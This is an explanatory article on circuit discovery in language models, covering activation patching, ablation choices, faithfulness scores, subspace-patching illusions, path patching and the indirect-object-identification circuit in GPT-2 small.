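# Circuit discovery in language models: how causal pathways are found and how progress is measured

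## What a circuit is

Circuit discovery is an area of research on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. It aims to find the small part of a model's internal computation that produces one particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or choosing the right name to end a sentence. To find it, researchers replace the value that an internal component produced, let the rest of the model run, and see how much the output changes. The components and connections found to matter for the behaviour form a circuit. Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps that a person can follow.

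The term "circuit" comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in parts of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They found neurons that respond to curves, dog heads and cars. They could often make sense of the weights between neurons too (the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another). A car detector, for example, takes input from window detectors at the top of its patch of the image and wheel detectors at the bottom. They use "feature" to mean a neuron or combination of neurons that responds to some property of the input, and "circuit" to mean a set of features together with the weights that join them. They described the claim that networks in general can be broken down into features and circuits as speculative.

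A year later Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, extended the programme to transformers, the architecture of most current language models. They compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it would explain the safety problems of existing models and perhaps help people anticipate those of future ones. The models they studied were toys with at most two layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a detailed circuit in a small but real language model. They named predicting what a model does on unfamiliar inputs, and finding and fixing its errors, as more immediate uses.

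Targeted fixes need circuits that are specific to one behaviour, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits for six tasks out of a model's larger components. The model lost about as much accuracy on a task when they knocked out another task's circuit as when they knocked out that task's own.

### The transformer as a graph

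A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector called an embedding, which is a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which passes through the layers one after another.

A layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) works on each position separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their result back into it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer's work as a sum, which in words is:

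stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

Components only add to the stream, so the input to a head in layer 9 is the embedding plus the output of every component in the layers below. Elhage and colleagues therefore think of the stream as a communication channel that components write to and any later component can read from. They also showed that the heads within a layer, though usually implemented as one large matrix multiplication, are mathematically the same as separate heads whose outputs add up. So it makes sense to ask how much a single head in layer 2 contributes to the input of a single head in layer 9.

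The nodes of the computation graph are the attention heads and MLPs, plus the embedding at the start and the logits at the end. An edge from one node to a later one represents the part of the later node's input that comes from the earlier node. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) traces this version of the graph, now the standard one, to ACDC, a search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. Wang and colleagues had earlier drawn their graph differently.

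GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP in each, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model's graph. The count is so high because every earlier node has a separate edge to each of a head's three inputs: the query and key, which together determine which positions the head draws on, and the value, which determines what it takes from them. The five models that Li and Subramani studied, which have two to four billion parameters, each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs. Researchers can also use single MLP neurons as nodes, of which those models have 229,376 to 350,208. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), a neuron-level graph can have billions of edges even for a fairly small model. Using heads and whole MLPs as nodes is a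 compromise that gives up some detail to keep the graph a workable size.

A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges proposed as the part of the model that produces a behaviour. The simplest well-known circuit has two attention heads. Suppose the text is "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", and the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the position of "urs", a previous-token head records that the token before was "D". At the final "D", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of the token there, "urs". The circuit depends on the edge that carries this information from the first head to the second. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, where one head can use the output of another in an earlier layer.

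Some authors make matching the model's behaviour part of the definition of a circuit. Hanna and colleagues, for example, define a circuit as the *minimal* subgraph whose behaviour matches that of the whole model. It is less confusing to treat the circuit as a proposal and the match as a test, since a proposed circuit can fail to match.

Most researchers now define a circuit in a language model relative to a task, so someone has to specify the task. Olah and colleagues didn't need to do this for image models, because they could read a circuit off the weights without choosing any set of inputs.

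### What fixes a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that tasks in this field have no formal specification. Researchers use a dataset instead. In practice, a researcher defines the task by choosing some prompts, a counterfactual partner for each prompt, and a way to measure the output.

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Picking the name that appears only once gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Searching for a circuit is useful only if the model does the task well. In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery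 methods, GPT-2 small got 92% of IOI prompts right but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, so there is little point in looking for its multiple-choice circuit.

Language-model research took the idea of pairing each prompt with an altered one from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the paper's example model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of that change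 passes through one neuron, the paper keeps the nurse sentence and sets only that neuron to its value on the man sentence. Researchers can run a network twice on the same sentence, while a medical trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The method also improved on probing, an older technique that trains a separate classifier to detect information inside a model, because probing can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

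For IOI, Hanna and colleagues made the counterfactual prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". No name is then repeated, and the model gives "Mary" and "John" about equal probability. Before the changed word, the two prompts are identical, and so are the values inside the model. Swapping values there does nothing, so the comparison can only show effects from the changed word onwards. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, which removes the names' identity as well as the repetition. Another option is to change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

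Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual largely defines the task. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, if the counterfactual swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is narrower than producing the right name. Two groups that both report "the IOI circuit" may therefore have been looking for circuits for different tasks.

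The usual output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But the average probability of the right name was only 49%. The rest went mostly to words other than the two names, which the logit difference leaves out. It measures the model's choice between the names, but not how the model came to predict a name.

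Some tasks need a measure other than the logit difference. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", any two-digit ending above 41 is sensible, so Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the later years and subtract the probabilities of the other years. Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference for every task, but acknowledge that no measure is perfect and that the choice of measure, like the choice of counterfactual, defines the task.

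### Ablation and faithfulness

Testing a circuit requires switching off everything outside it. This is done by ablation, which replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, but it is not obvious which value to use. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may depend on the average of an output as a constant, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task. They got noisy results with zero and used averages instead. Other researchers learn a constant that reduces performance as little as possible, or insert the value that the component takes on the counterfactual prompt. The advantages of the counterfactual value are that the model actually produces it on some input and that it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

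Hanna and colleagues spell the procedure out for edges. Let *z* be what an earlier node outputs in the current run and *z′* what it outputs on the counterfactual prompt. Each node then receives the sum, over all earlier nodes, of

i · z + (1 − i) · z′

where *i* is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. With every edge in, this is the ordinary model on the original prompt. With every edge out, it is the model on the counterfactual prompt. In between, *z* is generally not the value from an undisturbed run, because the earlier node may itself have received some replaced inputs. The effects of ablation carry forward through the graph.

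Faithfulness is how much of the model's behaviour survives this treatment. The common formula, which Mueller and colleagues and Rai, Geva and Yao both use, is

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(N) − m(empty))

Here *m* is the average logit difference, *C* the circuit with everything else ablated, *N* the full model, and "empty" the model with everything ablated.

For example, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on a set of IOI prompts, and 0.5 when every edge carries counterfactual values. A proposed circuit reaches 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the logit difference lost when every edge is ablated. Subtracting 0.5 ensures that the circuit gets no credit for the logit difference that remains without it.

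The ratio can fall below 0 or exceed 1. If another circuit reaches 4.7 in the same example, f is 1.2. This can happen because some components work against the right answer, and a circuit without them can outperform the full model. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small. A circuit that scores 1.2 is better than one that scores 0.8 if the aim is to find the parts that help with the task, but if the aim is to copy the model's computation, both are off by the same amount.

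The score also depends on the counterfactual. In the same example, a counterfactual that changes the second "John" to "Mary" would make the empty model favour "John", with a logit difference of −4.0. A circuit that still reached 3.3 would have f = 7.3 / 8.0, or 0.91. A faithfulness score therefore means little if it is reported without its counterfactual and type of ablation. Even with them, a high score does not prove that the circuit is the model's only way of doing the task.

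### From scores to a circuit

Faithfulness is only interesting if the circuit is small, because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that kept 1 to 2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance.

Most studies find circuits in much the same way. They assemble the pairs of prompts and score every node or edge by its effect on the output measure, averaged over the pairs on the assumption that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. They then use the scores to choose what to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, so that components that work against the answer stay in. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search, which adds edges one at a time, and then deleted any node left without an incoming or an outgoing edge. Once the circuit is chosen, researchers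 ablate everything else and compute faithfulness, preferably on prompts not used for scoring. Rai, Geva and Yao describe the usual stopping point as the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more.

A circuit can pass the faithfulness test even if nobody knows how it works. To explain it, researchers still have to work out what each remaining component does, as Wang and colleagues did for their attention heads.

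The methods differ mainly in how they score edges. The most direct way is to intervene on one edge, rerun the model and record the change. Doing this for every edge in GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs per pair of prompts.

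## Activation patching

Activation patching is the most direct way to find out whether a component matters for a task. Researchers swap the component's activation, which is its output on a particular prompt, for its activation on a different prompt. For one attention head and the IOI task, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Store the output of every component and note the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John").
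2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt, which here has "Sally" in place of the second "John", and store the same values.
3. Run the original prompt again, but when the model reaches the chosen head, overwrite the head's output with the one stored in step 2.
4. Let the later layers recompute from the altered residual stream.
5. Subtract the new logit difference from the one in step 1.

Researchers repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other head and average each head's score over many pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair need the same number of tokens, because each value stored from one prompt replaces the value at the same position in the other.

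The same steps work for an MLP, a head at a single position, or the whole residual stream at one position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises starting with the residual stream, then narrowing down to single components, and finally patching along paths, where the new value reaches only one chosen later component.

### Noising and denoising

The steps above put a counterfactual value into a run that was working, to see what breaks. This is noising. Denoising goes the other way: it puts an original value into the counterfactual run, to see what brings the behaviour back. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write the two scores as

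noising (natural indirect effect, NIE) = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising (pure indirect effect, PIE) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

Here *a* is the original prompt, *a′* is the counterfactual prompt, and *M* is the component. Y(a, M(a′)) is the logit difference when the model runs on the original prompt with *M* set to the value it takes on the counterfactual prompt. The names come from statistics, where usage differs. If the original prompt counts as the treatment, Judea Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the one called "pure" here.

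Noising tests whether the component's original value is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two can disagree badly. Suppose that heads A and B both report to the end of the prompt that "John" has appeared twice, that later layers need only one of these reports, and that the difference between the prompts reaches the output in no other way. The logit differences (invented for this example) might be:

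| Value of head A | Value of head B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 4.0 |
| counterfactual | original | 3.7 |
| original | counterfactual | 3.7 |
| counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.5 |

Noising head A gives 4.0 − 3.7 = 0.3, which is 9% of the full gap of 3.5 between the two prompts. Head A looks unimportant because head B still passes on the information that there is a repetition. Denoising head A gives 3.7 − 0.5 = 3.2, or 91% of the gap, because getting that information from one head is enough. Head B gets the same two scores. Someone who only used noising would discard both heads, although noising them together removes the whole effect.

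If later layers needed both heads' outputs, the middle rows might be 0.8 instead of 3.7. Noising would then give 3.2 and denoising 0.3. If the two heads' effects added up, the middle rows would be 2.25 and both methods would give 1.75. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the 3.7 case to an OR gate and the 0.8 case to an AND gate. They recommend denoising to find the parts of an OR gate and noising to find those of an AND gate. Nobody knows beforehand which kind a model contains, so it is worth running both methods.

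Real models have OR gates, such as the one in GPT-2 small formed by the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the prompt, and their backup heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both groups by noising, the name movers scored only 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups. The name movers score low because the backups take over when the name movers fail, an example of self-repair.

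Denoising can also miss components early in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. With random words as the counterfactual, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising them one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its original output already includes the effects of the earlier components, while the head's output has no effect without "Peace". A high denoising score therefore shows that the whole signal passes through a component, but not how the signal got there.

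### What to put in the component's place

Patching with a counterfactual value is one form of ablation, and other forms can give very different scores. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways ablation hurts a model. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers need. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value introduces misleading information, so that later layers may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A measure of importance should capture the effect of deletion and as little of the effect of spoofing as possible.

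| Ablation | Question it answers | Does the component produce this value by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component adds nothing to the residual stream? | Rarely |
| Mean | What happens if it gives the same average output on every prompt? | Usually not exactly |
| Counterfactual | How much does the output depend on what differs between the two prompts? | Yes, on the counterfactual prompt |
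| Optimal | How well can the model do if this component tells it nothing about the prompt? | Usually not |

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to those of the intact model. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage. Zero and the mean are also constants, and the damage from randomly drawn values is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. If zero ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the excess is therefore entirely due to spoofing.

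For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by those two methods came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation did 89% as much damage as counterfactual ablation, and the two ranked components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The rank correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation was 0.59.

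Spoofing also makes circuits bigger. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining good performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. This is probably because zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers.

Counterfactual and optimal ablation suit different purposes. Counterfactual ablation leaves in place whatever the two prompts have in common, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between two names but a drawback for measuring everything the component contributes. It also needs a matched partner for every prompt, which is easy to write for IOI but may not exist for more general behaviour.

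Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs that this disrupts the model's normal workings. On ordinary IOI prompts, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" produced the same pattern with the names' roles switched. When the second "John" was noised instead, the name movers gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered all of the logit difference after the name swap, but only about half of it after the noise.

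Patching in a counterfactual value can put the model in a state it never reaches on its own, even though the component does produce that value on some input, because the other components keep their values from a different prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a disc. Suppose all of a model's natural activations for some class lie within a distance r of a central point. Combining the horizontal coordinate of an activation at the right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of one at the top edge gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that enough of these swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Their proof concerns the coordinates of one vector, but patching one head out of 144 mixes two runs in a similar way.

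Patching can push an activation outside its natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if the difference triggers computation that the model would not otherwise perform. That is a particular concern when researchers patch only part of an activation.

### How the prompt and the measure change the answer

Patching can only find components that handle what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" should locate the components that recall facts about a landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" should instead locate where the model represents the language of the text, and may not affect recall of the fact.

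Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of counterfactual matters for IOI. They denoised every attention head in GPT-2 small over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When the counterfactual changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but only one of the three name movers. When it instead replaced the first "John" and the first "Mary" with unrelated names and left the second "John" unchanged, they detected all three name movers and two heads that work against the right answer, but none of the steering heads.

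Both results are correct. The first counterfactual keeps the same two names but changes which one is repeated. The second changes the names themselves, which are what the name mover heads copy. A researcher who used only one of these counterfactuals would miss a large part of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt while exploring, to learn what each component tracks, and then changing everything that matters for the task when testing the finished circuit.

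The output measure can hide components too. GPT-2 small gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03 when the second "John" is changed to "Mary", so a head that works against that answer can't lower its probability by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detecting such a head was a drop of 0.027. They missed one of the two known heads of this kind because it lowered the probability by only 0.022. They detected both with the logit difference, which has no lower bound. When all the names in the counterfactual were new, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

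The same contribution can also change probability by different amounts, depending on its starting value. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is cruder still, because it ignores every contribution that doesn't change the top answer and gives all the credit to the one that does. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the patch, misses little but also registers changes unrelated to the task.

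Both papers recommend the logit difference as the metric. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 gets about the same score whatever the other heads do.

The logit difference can mislead, though, when a patch breaks the model. Suppose the difference is 4.0 on the original prompt and −4.0 on the counterfactual. A patch that leaves the model with no preference for either name brings the difference to 0 and appears to restore half of the behaviour. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether the right name's logit rose or the wrong name's fell. Computing several measures takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and agreement between them is a good sign.

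### Patching a single direction

One head or MLP can carry several kinds of information, so researchers also try to patch only the part of an activation that encodes one of them. They pick a direction in the space of activations, a unit vector *v*, and change the activation only along it:

new h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

*h* is the activation in the run being patched, and *h′* is the activation from the other prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction for which the patch changes the model's answer as intended.

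Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't use the direction. In their example, a network with three hidden units turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always 0, so they call it dormant.

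Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output that an input of 5 gives. But the third unit, which produces the output in the unpatched model, stays at 1. The patching formula takes the difference between the prompts from the disconnected unit and writes it into the dormant one.

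"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The target was the signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and each patch was scored by how much of the logit difference it removed. Patching the entire hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP raised the difference by 8%, yet patching a single direction inside that activation, found with DAS, removed 46.7%. An MLP in this model has 3,072 hidden neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on later layers. Once the part of the direction in those dimensions was taken out, the patch removed only 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and still removed 127.5% after the same correction.

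Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the correction to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees produces the effect, and it fails because only 20% of the effect survives. Natural activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may have a large ignored part. They also point out that the suspicious MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they take this as a failure to find anything. A patch could halve a very small logit difference without changing any answers. A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so there was no reason to expect the directions to generalise.

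The objection to the correction is sound, and it means that a drop in effect can't prove an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the labels in the small network are artificial, since rotating the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the real one. In GPT-2 small, though, the comparison with the whole MLP still counts against reading the 46.7% as evidence that the MLP carries the signal. That reading requires the MLP to hold two opposite signals that cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider implausible because similar directions probably exist in many MLPs. The two groups nearly agree on where the information is. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, DAS changed the answer in about 4% of cases in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

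*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often interventions succeed through pathways the model doesn't normally use. It added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stay silent on every prompt in the test, so any intervention that activates them has gone outside the model's normal computation. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When the pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on this task relied mainly on them. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, whose own signal is strong, but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Checking how far a patched activation lies from natural ones didn't expose the false successes. On the pronoun task, patched activations that succeeded through a planted pathway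 tended to lie closer to natural ones than those from genuine successes.

Liu and Chen found few signs of illusions in the unmodified models. They forced later neurons back into their normal range and checked whether the effect of a patch disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on abnormal activity, and none did when the patch replaced the whole residual stream at one position. But when they barred DAS from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B appeared to depend on abnormal activity. Illusions could be more common than these figures suggest, however, because the check missed most planted cases of one kind. It caught 80 to 94% of those in which single neurons left their normal range, but no more than 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neurons was unusual. Patching whole heads and MLPs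 carries less risk of illusions than DAS, because it doesn't optimise the patch to produce the desired answer.

### The cost of exact patching

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model) for each component and each pair of prompts. Storing the activations takes two more runs per pair. For the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small and 500 pairs, this means 1,000 ordinary runs and 78,000 patched ones. Using both noising and denoising doubles the number of patched runs, and patching each position separately multiplies it by the length of the prompt. Since nothing before the patch changes, researchers can reuse the stored values for the earlier layers, which saves about half the computation if the components are spread evenly through the model.

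This is feasible for a small model, but scoring the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on the same prompts takes over 16 million patched runs. Larger models have more components, and each run takes more compute. Most automatic methods therefore use gradients to estimate the result of patching.

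## Path patching and the first detailed circuit

Activation patching shows that a head matters, but not which later components use its output. Overwriting the output of a head in layer 7 affects every later head, every later MLP and the logits, so the score is the total effect over all these routes. To identify the edges of a circuit, researchers need to measure the effect along each route separately. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to do this for the IOI task.

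### How path patching works

Path patching changes the output of one head, the sender, and lets the change arrive only at a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. As in activation patching, researchers first run both prompts and store the activations. Two more runs follow:

1. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its counterfactual output and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Record the value that the receiver would take.
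2. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

Freezing the heads in step 1 blocks the other routes. Otherwise, heads between the sender and the receiver would respond to the sender's new output and pass the effect on. In step 2 the sender has its original output again, so the change reaches the logits only through the receiver.

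Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a network of two layers, each of which adds its result to its input. Suppose that the first layer doubles its input and the second multiplies its input by ten (the numbers are invented). An input of 1 becomes 1 + 2 = 3 after the first layer and 3 + 30 = 33 after the second. For a counterfactual input of 2, the first layer's own output is 4 instead of 2. Patching in that 4 gives:

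| Where the first layer's new output goes | Final output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (patching the node) | 5 + 50 = 55 | 22 |
| Only to the final sum | 5 + 30 = 35 | 2 |
| Only to the second layer | 3 + 50 = 53 | 20 |

Patching the node gives only the total effect, 22. Path patching shows that 20 of this passes through the second layer and the other 2 does not. The two parts add up to the total because both layers are linear, but layers in a language model are generally not linear.

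Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any number of paths by giving each path from input to output its own copy of the input. If f₀ and f₁ are the two layers, the network becomes

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four copies have the same value, this is the ordinary network. To test the claim that only some paths matter, researchers put the counterfactual input into the copies on all the other paths and measure how much the output changes. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which makes 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, before splitting the attention layers into heads. Researchers can't test them all, so they need a good guess about where to look.

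### The IOI circuit, from the output backwards

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, started at the logits. They path-patched every head to find those that affect the logits directly, then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. They averaged each score over more than 200 pairs of prompts, and the counterfactual in each pair used three unrelated names. The example prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

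Patching any one of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0). From the last word of the prompt, these heads attend mostly to "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three the name mover heads.

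Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being too confident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Attention depends on queries and keys, and "Mary" comes so early that its key is unlikely to contain much about the task, so they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries at the last word. They found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". They are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

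S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John". They could be passing on which name to avoid, or which position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the first two names, for example, keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves its first occurrence. These were the logit differences:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
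|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The heads carry both signals, but position matters more, and reversing it alone makes the model prefer "John". The results roughly fit 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or reversed name.

The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from earlier heads. Path patching into their values identified two groups of heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", because previous-token heads have recorded at "went" that the word before was "John". An induction head normally raises the logit of the word it attends to, but here the S-inhibition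 heads use its output as a position signal. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of both groups with outputs that had the wrong position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the position signal.

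To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over, an early example of self-repair. They added eight of these to the circuit as backup name movers, using a cutoff they described as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the name movers, while the rest divide their attention between the names or favour "John".

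The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Do the same by way of the word after it |
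| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last word | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last word | Take over if the name movers fail |

That is 18% of the model's heads, but only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position, since each head matters at just one position. (The abstract that Wang and colleagues have on the website of the ICLR conference gives 28 heads, while the paper itself lists 26.)

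### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, with every head outside it mean-ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** for every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K changes F(C without K) a lot.

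The faithfulness gap was 0.46, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour. This percentage is a plain ratio to the full model, without the correction for an empty circuit that later work uses. The study only ablated heads, so the circuit also kept every MLP intact. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first took the model's logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that a gap between two averages can hide errors, since prompts on which the circuit scores too high cancel out prompts on which it scores too low.

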